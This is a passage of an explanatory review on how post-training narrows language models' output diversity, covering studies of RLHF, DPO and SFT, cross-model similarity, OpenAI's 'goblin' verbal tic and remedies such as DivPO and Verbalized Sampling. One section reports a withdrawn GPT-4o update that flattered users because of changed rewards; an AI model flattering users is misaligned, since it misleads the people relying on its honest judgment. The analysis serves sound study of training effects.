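Earlier research attributed more of the loss of variety to the training method. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They compared models after SFT on human-written summaries and after further RL against a reward model, sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RL, a model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though they implied and contradicted one another about as often as before.

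RL also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. The reward model's scoring could not fully explain this, because the effect did not appear when the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each post from the SFT model and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest. They found no clear difference in variety on general instructions, possibly because the measures work poorly on long replies.

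Kirk and colleagues' results are compatible with those for Olmo 3. They measured the loss of variety from the SFT model onwards, and that model had learned from summaries written by many different people. Lambert explains that SFT penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything in its training data, so the model tends to reproduce the breadth of that data. By this reasoning, SFT should produce a narrow model if the text comes from two teachers, but not if it comes from thousands of Reddit users.

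RL has a different objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that narrow output is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. With the usual penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model, the best possible model follows the same rule as curation with many candidates, except that β divides each reward. For two replies *a* and *b* with rewards *r*, this gives:

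new odds of *a* against *b* = old odds × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / β)

Suppose the baking chatbot blames yeast nine times as often as a cold kitchen, and the reward for blaming yeast is 0.1 higher. With β at 1, the odds of blaming yeast rise from 9 to about 10. At 0.1 they rise to about 24, and at 0.01 to almost 200,000. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting, at which a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³.

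If both replies receive the same reward, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for any value of β, so weakening the penalty would not make the rarer reply more likely.

In a simple test, Qwen2.5-3B received equal rewards for writing "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model already preferred. The formula alone predicts this only if that preference was already overwhelming, so the training process probably added to the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which maximising the average reward causes the collapse and the penalty only counteracts it.

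GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' messages to a chatbot, with a reward model scoring its replies. Two common RL methods raised the score for variety of wording from 0.41 to about 0.50, but lowered the score for variety of meaning from 0.22 to 0.19. RL alone produced the same pattern as in Olmo 3, although the change in meaning was much smaller.

The theory explains well why a slight preference can crowd out alternatives, and it also applies to DPO, which optimises for the same solution. But it is a poor guide to how much variety a particular run will lose, because it describes a perfectly trained model and developers stop long before that point. RL-Zero had no penalty and kept 93 percent of its variety, partly because many of the 15 tasks had little to do with its rewards. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, which should have kept the model closer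 to the more varied SFT model, variety fell further. The theory also leaves out where the rewards come from. Human raters may prefer text that sounds familiar, in which case the reward would favour typical replies from the start.

### A narrow default and a lost alternative

Sampling replies to a neutral prompt shows what a model does by default, but not whether it could still do something else if a user asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) separate the two in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They call a shift towards one perspective "default collapse" and a reduced ability to adopt another on request "steerability loss".

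The researchers used questions about everyday decisions on which reasonable people differ, each with two possible actions. A question on individualism, for example, might set a person's own plans against their family's wishes. The questions cover six cultural values, and they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each value. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RL with a reward model on Llama 3.1.

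At each point in training, they gave the model questions it had not seen, in three forms:

- **Default:** the question alone.
- **Steering:** the question with an instruction to answer according to one side's values. A model passed only if it could follow either side.
- **Recognition:** the question with a request to identify which answer expresses a given side's values.

With SFT, the models began choosing the trained side on nearly all questions early in the first pass through the data, even if they had initially favored the other side. The shift also appeared on subjects missing from the training data and in answers in the models' own words. The models could follow either side at first, but became less able to do so as training continued. With DPO and RL, this ability declined more when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

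Most failures to follow an instruction looked like inability rather than unwillingness, because the models usually failed the recognition question too. By the end of SFT, Llama 3.1 scored near zero on both steering and recognition. A small amount of further training on recognition questions raised both scores to over 90 percent and left the trained default largely intact. Some of this recovery may come from the similar wording of the steering and recognition prompts.

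Multiple-choice questions probably make the loss look larger than it is. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training. The training was deliberately extreme, with every SFT example favouring the same side, whereas a developer would mix many goals and kinds of data. The experiment is good evidence that one-sided training can remove an alternative, but it doesn't show how often this happens in released chatbots.

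Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty, for departing from the developer's chosen mix of perspectives. In theory, it changes how often each perspective appears but not the relative odds of replies within a perspective. In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they rewarded one side of one value while moving the mix of views on another closer to the target.

Their experiments tested values, not tone, but a chatbot trained only on brisk replies might similarly become unable to write a gentle one. Open Character Training counted it as a success when a trained persona persisted after an instruction to drop the role, but that persistence is a failure for a user who wants a different manner.

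### When narrowing is wanted

A user who asks what temperature kills yeast gains nothing from getting a different answer each time. Most of the variety that Olmo 3 lost on HumanEval was similarly unhelpful, since training mainly removed programs that didn't work. Low variety is still a drawback when a model's usual answer is wrong, because a user who asks again to check is likely to get the same mistake. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers made nearly every version of Olmo 3 less accurate than taking a single answer.

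A consistent character also requires some narrowing. If a developer wants the baking chatbot to sound dry and patient, its replies to different questions should be similar in manner, though not necessarily in content. Someone who asks for ten bakery names wants ten different ideas, and the chatbot can present them all in the same dry voice. Embedding distance measures mostly content, so the developer needs a separate test of manner to check whether the character is consistent.

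The losses are hardest to justify in creative writing and on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the effective number of different replies among 16 from Olmo 3 fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both the Think and Instruct lines. Think's replies still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different views or just inconsistency.

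None of the four measures shows which views have disappeared. A model could score well by defending one political position in many different ways, and another could score badly even though each of its short, similar replies mentions all the main positions. To find out which views are missing, someone has to classify the position each reply takes, as Dierking and colleagues did.

They also give an example of a harmless default. A chatbot may suggest a recipe with animal products when it knows nothing about the user, as long as it changes the recipe once the user mentions being vegan. The same test works for style. If a developer wants brisk replies, 16 similar ones are not a concern, provided the chatbot can still write a gentle one when a user asks.

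## Evidence from chatbots in use

Olmo 3's developers published a copy of the model from each stage of training, so researchers could see at which stage its outputs became less varied. Companies rarely do this for the chatbots most people use. Outsiders can compare the replies of finished models, but to learn what caused a fault, they depend largely on what the developer chooses to report.

### One question, many models

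In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 questions with no single right answer that people had asked GPT-4. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these, including requests for a motto and for a metaphor about time. Each model answered every question 50 times, at settings that allowed plenty of randomness. The researchers then compared the replies' embeddings, where a similarity of 1 indicates the same meaning.

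Among the 25 models with detailed results, a single model's replies to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Replies from different models were almost as close, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. The average was 0.81 between the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. When asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

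Some of the gap between 0.8 and the 0.1 to 0.2 similarity of replies to different questions is expected. Two replies to the same question share a subject, a language and usually a length, so they will score fairly high even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues describe the lower figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from the original study's responses from 43 models. They paired replies that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers distinguished ideas. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase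 variety. Models therefore repeat ideas, but a similarity score of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of this than it first appears.

A second measure has a similar problem. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar replies across all 25 models and found that they came from about 8 different models on average. If every model had its own distinctive replies, the average would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable, so the models overlap but are far from identical.

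The study's best-known example is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues charted the replies and saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the original replies, 90 percent mentioned a river and only 3 percent mentioned weaving, so most replies shared a single idea, with a scattering of rarer ones. Time was also among the least varied of twelve topics they tried. In a new test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, replies from the same model still had an average similarity of about 0.8.

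Neither study shows whether people would do better. Comparing time to a river is one of the oldest metaphors, so a group of people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

### A comparison with teachers

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a human baseline of 1,477 practice problems from an American mathematics curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on students' essays. The models wrote problems for the same units and comments on the same essays. The researchers removed anything unsolvable, inaccurate or irrelevant so that it would not count as variety.

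They also tried two prompts that asked for variety. One requested 20 possible responses with a probability for each, and the other requested 20 responses reflecting different teaching values. The table shows how similar in meaning pairs of texts were, on average, for the two commercial models, so lower numbers mean more variety. Where the table gives a range, it covers the results from the two prompts.

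| Author | Maths, plain prompt | Maths, asked for variety | Feedback, plain prompt | Feedback, asked for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | n/a | 0.25 | n/a |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.29–0.30 |

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were both far more repetitive than people. Asking for variety closed most of the gap in mathematics, and Gemini matched the human score. Tan and colleagues report a remaining gap for these two models of 66 percent in wording and 27 percent in meaning, but in their detailed results those figures appear only as averages over all six models. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini alone, the gaps are about 27 percent in wording and 18 percent in meaning.

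The more serious difference was in the tasks students were given. The task was a calculation in about 49 percent of the human-written problems, compared with 81 percent of the models' problems under a plain prompt and 64 percent under a prompt for variety. Finding the mistake in someone's reasoning and matching an equation to its graph each made up less than 1 percent of the models' tasks, and prompting for variety hardly changed this. Changing a problem's subject from sleeping bags to bus fares improves its embedding score without changing what the student has to do.

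The essay comments followed the same pattern. About 73 percent of the models' comments asked for a mechanical fix, such as a spelling correction, compared with 48 percent of the teachers' comments. People also favoured these routine tasks, and the models exaggerated that preference.

The mathematics comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human problems come from a planned course whose writers presumably avoided repeating themselves, while a model given a plain prompt wrote each problem without access to the others. That may be why results improved so much when a model wrote 20 problems at once, but this cannot explain why calculation problems remained so common.

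### Why similar replies don't prove copying

DeepSeek-V3's similarity to GPT-4o is not enough to show that DeepSeek trained it on GPT-4o's outputs. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear but may include shared data sources and contamination from synthetic text.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the models were trained on the same human text. Companies pretrain on many of the same books and web pages, so two models could both call time a river even if neither was trained on the other's replies. For post-training, companies may also buy data from the same suppliers or use the same public datasets.

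Another possibility is that different companies reward the same things. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese construction that means "not X, but Y", as in "bread is not a food, but a memory". Models from five companies used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as human writers, although the people had answered different prompts. In a sample of 307 uses by the models, 53 percent were correct but unneeded, usually because nobody had suggested X or the reply had already ruled it out. A third of the human uses were also correct but unneeded, though that sample had only 33 uses.

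The researchers then reversed the sentence to "Y, not X" and had five reward models score both versions. Three of the five scored the original higher in 68 to 77 percent of comparisons that were not ties, even when the correction was unneeded. Two language-model judges also rated unneeded corrections about as highly as useful ones. If several companies use reward models with this bias, their chatbots could all develop the tic independently.

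Some of the training records fit this explanation. In all five families of open models that Peng and colleagues examined, the construction was more common after SFT than before, and in the two families with a DPO version, it was more common still after DPO. The public preference data for those two families also contained it more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, by 15 percent in one and 27 percent in the other. But nobody retrained a model without those examples, and SFT data written by other models could have introduced the construction. Most of the open models also used it less than people did, so these stages alone don't account for the high rates in commercial chatbots.

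Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models. They had 25 people rate each of 750 replies and compared the average ratings with automatic scores. The scores matched human ratings less well among replies that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of these replies above the others, training will favour it for no good reason. If several companies' reward models arbitrarily favour the same kind of reply, each chatbot's replies will become less varied and the chatbots will also become more alike.

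*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises research that could not explain the overuse of English words such as "delve" by a model's architecture or training data, and that suggests learning from human feedback as the cause instead. The same review cites an estimate that people used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A company that trains a model on recent scientific papers will therefore accidentally include some text from its rivals' models, diluted by human writing. Its model will absorb some of their phrasing even if the company never queries their chatbots.

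Post-training can produce a tic even from human examples. Tan and colleagues used SFT to train two small models on the teachers' comments. Questions appeared in 27 percent of the human comments and 41.5 percent of the trained models' comments. The trained models often used stock lines such as "Why is this relevant?" Both models had already been post-trained, perhaps on some synthetic text, but the tic was far less common in the teachers' data.

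Shared mistakes or arbitrary details, such as the same invented name, would be better evidence of copying than a shared metaphor. Even an exact match may have another explanation. Jiang and colleagues report that two models gave the same nine-word motto for a page about success, but both are Qwen models, so they probably share training data.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

Developers can examine their own training records, as OpenAI did after ChatGPT began to mention goblins and other small creatures often in its explanations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces the habit to one personality setting.

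The first signs came in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was checking the model for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

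The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. In March 2026, a Hacker News user, pants2, asked *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* One commenter suggested that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine", and that a model might pick up such metaphors because they convey a lot of meaning in one word.

That might explain why the metaphor was available to the model, but not where it appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, with a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". By those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions of the word as ChatGPT's other responses.

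The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare the scores of responses the model had written during RL that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the scores of responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses that mentioned the creatures.

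That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't show how much higher the scores were. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs that mentioned them would probably have scored higher in about half of the datasets, so 76.2 percent suggests a real effect of unknown size. The effect didn't need to be large, because small differences in reward compound over repeated selection, as in the earlier example of the yeast metaphor.

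The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. For example, if they rose from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it. Most users would still have seen very few mentions of goblins.

OpenAI describes a loop that could then carry the habit into later models:

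1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a creature metaphor.
3. The model writes such metaphors more often in later training samples.
4. Developers reuse some of those samples as SFT data.
5. Training on them makes the model still more likely to write about creatures.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured a rise in creature words, their concentration in Nerdy responses, and a bias toward them in the reward. It also measured a parallel rise in these words with and without the Nerdy prompt. When it searched the SFT data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

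OpenAI presents the claim that Nerdy training caused the wider habit as an inference from these facts. It is a good inference, since the reward is a specific possible cause of the increase and the two rates rose together. But OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward to test whether it would still develop the goblin habit.

OpenAI provides less evidence about how much reusing outputs contributed. RL alone could have spread the habit, because the same weights produce responses with and without the Nerdy prompt. Reusing the responses in SFT could have spread it further. OpenAI has not published how many creature examples the SFT data contained, or an estimate of how much of the increase they caused.

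Four training runs could separate the two effects: one with both the biased reward and the creature examples, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. Until someone does this, the goblins are not proof that a model's habits grow simply because it trains on its own outputs. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, SFT on a model's own answers mostly preserved a trait or let it fade. It is plausible that the reward made the habit grow and SFT helped it survive from one model to the next, but this goes beyond what OpenAI has shown.

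The habit is not evidence of collapse either, since OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy or of overall variety.

### Whether later models kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. This is further evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

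OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Training had already finished, so OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as Gizmodo reported, and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question.

The habit outlasted these fixes for at least a short time. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (5 May 2026) quotes lines ChatGPT produced while helping the writer with a presentation, such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin" and "Tiny ribbon goblin, wearing a Microsoft badge". This single conversation can't show how common the habit still was, and the writer, who had just read about the goblins, was more likely than most users to notice them.

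For newer models, the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It suggests a prompt that bans "delve", "genuinely", "Bottom Line:" and other stock phrases, but no creature words. Their absence is consistent with the filtering having worked, but it doesn't show how often the model uses them. OpenAI has apparently not published that rate for any model after GPT-5.5.

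The guide shows that another tic has lasted. It tells developers to forbid "X, not Y" phrasing that brings up an alternative nobody asked about, the fault Peng and colleagues studied in Chinese. The Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 had already banned a version of it. The goblins came largely from one reward that OpenAI could remove, but a preference for this kind of contrast may run through many reward models and datasets.

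### A fault that came from changing the reward

By contrast, OpenAI attributes the flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 to changes in what training rewarded. Its supervised fine-tuning used responses written by people or existing models, but OpenAI does not list the reuse of model outputs as a cause.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

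Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest reply about doubling the salt 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.4 higher.

| What the developer changes | Calculation | Advantage of the honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Adds user ratings at half weight | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Cuts the main reward's weight to 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
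| Does both | 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 | −0.02 |

Training would still favour honesty after either change alone, but it would favour flattery after both. A developer who only tested the changes separately would not see this shift.

OpenAI's account is an inference too. OpenAI published it about a week after the release and gave no results from retraining the model without the user ratings. The company said only that each change "may have played a part".

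### Catching faults of style before release

Before the release, several expert testers said that GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. But OpenAI's pre-release tests did not cover sycophancy, their results looked good, and the users in its A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it because of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

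The A/B test was small, but its more basic weakness was that it measured whether people liked the replies, and flattery is a fault that people often like, at least at first. Testing the model on more users would have measured their approval more precisely but left this weakness in place. A more direct test would have been to give the model bad plans and see whether it endorsed them.

Detecting an increase in mentions of goblins requires a different kind of test. Each mention is harmless and might even be charming, so a person reading single replies has little reason to object. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 of every 1,000 replies and the next model does so 175 percent more often. A tester who reads 200 replies from the new model has about a 42 percent chance of seeing any mention of goblins, and seeing one would not show that the rate had risen. A program that counted words in 100,000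 replies from each model would find goblins in about 100 replies from the old model and 275 from the new one.

Such a program should compare every word and short phrase, because nobody would have thought to search for "pigeon". It should also report results separately for each personality. In the first check, OpenAI counted "goblin" only because one researcher happened to notice it, and the link to the Nerdy setting emerged months later. Someone then has to read examples in context, since a filter that removed every animal word would also have removed legitimate uses of "frog".

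Developers can run OpenAI's comparison of rewards even earlier, before training the chatbot, and correct a reward model that consistently gives higher scores to replies with a certain word. Once the model is finished, it may be too late to fix a tic properly. OpenAI's employees caught the goblins in GPT-5.5 during testing, but the company still had to rely on an instruction telling the model to avoid them.

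Informal testing was useful in both cases, but only when the company acted on it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new models before release, and treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when the metrics looked good. GPT-5.1 came out about six months later, and the first goblin metaphors appeared in its responses. Stopping that launch over a few odd metaphors would have been hard to justify, but routine word counts could have led OpenAI to start looking for the cause before GPT-5.5 began training.

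## Tests of ways to preserve variety

Developers can rarely fix a loss of diversity by removing a single cause, the way OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins. Researchers have therefore tried changing the training method, the prompt and the training data. They tested most of these remedies on stories, short questions or code, and hardly any on multi-turn conversations.

### Keeping the range of the base model

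Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that the variety of models' stories rose with model size among base models but fell with size among instruction-tuned ones. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and had another model label each story's location, genre and six other features. Variety apparently fell because a larger model fits its post-training data more closely, including the narrow range of subjects in it.

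Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates what a reply is about from how the model writes it:

1. In pretraining, short tags for topic, place, characters and so on precede each passage, and the model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. In SFT, the example replies have tags too, but the loss ignores them. The model learns how to write a good reply on a given subject without learning which subjects the examples favour.
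3. In use, the model writes its own tags and then a reply to fit them.

A set of bedtime stories about foxes could then teach a model to write bedtime stories without teaching it to choose foxes.

The base model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56 for variety. Ordinary SFT reduced this to 6.88, while the annotated version scored 8.30, closing about 85 percent of the gap. In the two smaller models, the method closed about 73 and 56 percent. Average scores on reasoning and knowledge tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT, and variety also rose on three sets of chat prompts.

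The main drawback is that the tags must be used from pretraining onward. When the researchers added them only at SFT, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 7.06, against 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary SFT. A developer who starts from someone else's base model would therefore miss most of the benefit. The tags also describe subject matter, not wording, so there is no reason to expect them to reduce verbal tics.

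### Altering supervised fine-tuning

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, change the SFT loss rather than pretraining. They attribute the fall in variety to the model neglecting rare patterns in the SFT data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. Their loss, called TOFU, has a part that addresses each problem.

To counter neglect, TOFU multiplies each token's influence on training by (1 − *p*)^γ − γ*p*(1 − *p*)^(γ−1) log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. With γ at 2, a token the model predicts with 90 percent probability keeps about 3 percent of its usual influence, while one it predicts with 20 percent probability gets about 116 percent. To counter forgetting, TOFU calculates the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's predictions. If the model gives "yeast" 80 percent and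 "salt" 20 percent, the copy might have 94 and 6. Because the copy is already more confident about yeast, training pushes the model toward yeast less strongly, and the model's real predictions stay more spread out.

The table shows the results for OLMo-2-13B. Overlap measures how much wording a model's replies to the same prompt share, so lower overlap means more variety. A model judge scored quality out of 5. The last row shows the results for λ-PR, an earlier altered loss.

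| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

TOFU's gain in variety seems to outweigh its drawbacks here, while λ-PR's variety comes with bad writing. TOFU's mathematics results are less encouraging. On GSM8K, it raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in several attempts from 81.7 to 88.0 percent, but lowered the average success rate per attempt from 60.1 to 46.8 percent. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe average success as flat or slightly lower, which is fair for most of their results but not for this one. They tested single prompts and did not establish what happens when preference training follows. In Olmo 3's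 Instruct line, DPO removed a good deal of the variety that SFT had left.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) describes a method that involves a similar trade-off and uses the model's own unfiltered outputs. The model solves a problem, then sees its solution and writes a different one, and so on until it has five. The researchers delete the earlier attempts from each prompt and run SFT on all five solutions as if the model had written each one from scratch.

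Training Qwen3-4B on solutions produced by asking for something different each time raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three coding benchmarks. Training on five solutions written independently changed that share by between −3.4 and +1.8 points, so the gain came from asking for different solutions. Success on a single attempt fell by about 2 points on two benchmarks and by 6 on the third.

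A hundred varied attempts are worth more to a programmer with automatic tests than one slightly better attempt, but a chatbot's user usually reads only one reply. If the baking chatbot were trained this way, it would be more likely to give its fifth-best explanation for flat bread as its first answer. The researchers tested only code and only one round of training, so they don't claim that the gain would last over repeated rounds.

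### Preferring rare but good replies

Ordinary DPO often uses the highest-scoring reply as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how this pair is chosen. Its method, DivPO, groups the replies that score near the top of the range as good and those near the bottom as bad. It then uses the rarest good reply as the preferred one and the most common bad reply as the rejected one.

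Suppose someone asks for a name for a bakery, and the model offers five, with scores from 0.2 to 1.0. The developer counts names that score in the top 30 percent of that range as good and names that score in the bottom 30 percent as bad. The cut-offs are then 0.76 and 0.44.

| Reply | Score | Probability under the model | Ordinary DPO | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Bread | 1.0 | 20% | Better | |
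| Flour Power | 0.9 | 12% | | |
| Second Rise | 0.8 | 1% | | Better |
| The Bakery Shop | 0.4 | 8% | | Worse |
| Bread Bread Bread | 0.2 | 0.5% | Worse | |

Ordinary DPO makes the most common name even more common. In this pair, DivPO accepts a score 0.2 points lower to promote a name that the model rarely generates.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented people with a name, a birthplace and a job. It named more than a tenth of them Astrid. Distinct values averaged 24 percent of valid outputs before training, 9 percent after DPO on fresh samples and 54 percent after DivPO on fresh samples. In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6 percent more varied than DPO's but scored 6.4 percent lower for quality.

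The gain was much smaller in whole stories. The researchers gave the word lists to the original Llama and had it write a paragraph from each. Stories written for the same title contained about 15 percent more distinct words with DivPO's lists than with DPO's, but scored about 2 percent lower. The study did not test conversation. Selecting for variety also risks rewarding oddity. *DIVE* (2025), which likewise selects varied preference examples, found that using variety as the only criterion can hurt accuracy, so it discards extreme outliers first.

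### Asking for several replies at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, change the prompt instead of retraining the model. The prompt asks for a set number of responses, such as five, with a probability for each, and can ask for unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10. In their account, a model that has lost variety gives the most typical response to a request, so it gives the most typical joke when asked for one joke but a varied set when asked for a spread of jokes.

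One study traces the original loss of variety to human raters, who tend to favour familiar text. To test for this "typicality bias", the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two replies in each pair had the same rating for correctness, but the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The researchers model the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of that probability, and estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

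If typicality bias has strength α, preference training with penalty β raises the original odds between two equally good replies to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, and odds of 2 to 1 become about 100 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that equal rewards leave the odds unchanged, but typicality bias would mean that equally good replies seldom get equal rewards.

The bias is probably real, but α may be too high, because two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The bias also can't explain most of the loss in the team's own test of Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, because most of that loss came before any preference training. With a plain prompt, the variety of the model's poems fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after SFT, and then to 10.8 percent after DPO. With Verbalized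 Sampling, it stayed at about 30 percent throughout, roughly two thirds of the base model's level.

Human raters found more variety with Verbalized Sampling than with a plain prompt, but asking for probabilities did not always make much difference. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with a plain prompt, 2.93 with a prompt that only asked for five jokes, and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. The corresponding scores for stories were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. The basic version of the Verbalized Sampling prompt lowered quality somewhat, and more so in smaller models.

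Later tests of Verbalized Sampling had mixed results. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 93 percent with the simple request and 78 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. In *Creative Priming* (2026), Verbalized Sampling gave more variety than a rival method on all four models, but its quality score fell from 89.7 to 85.2 on GPT-5.4 and from 90.6 to 83.2 on GPT-5-nano.

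Zhang and colleagues tested the method on conversation by having the model play a person being persuaded to donate to charity. With the method, the amounts it donated came closer to those of real participants. GPT-4.1 did as well as a small model fine-tuned on real people's replies, though its language remained more complex than real participants' language. The result is useful to developers who need simulated users, but it doesn't show how the method would affect an assistant's replies.

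Sample stories from the Verbalized Sampling paper also show why low variety and stylistic tics need separate remedies. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", a plain prompt produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves a cold bed. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about an email from a friend, the death of the last star and a DJ's collapse. The plots varied, but two of the three still used the "not X, but Y" construction: the star's end "wasn't a violent explosion" but a gentle fade, and the DJ's music stops with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence".

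### Whether lost variety can come back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is in use. However, the only inference-time change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. They did not test prompts that ask for several answers at once, so their conclusion may not conflict with the finding that such a prompt recovers two thirds of the lost diversity.

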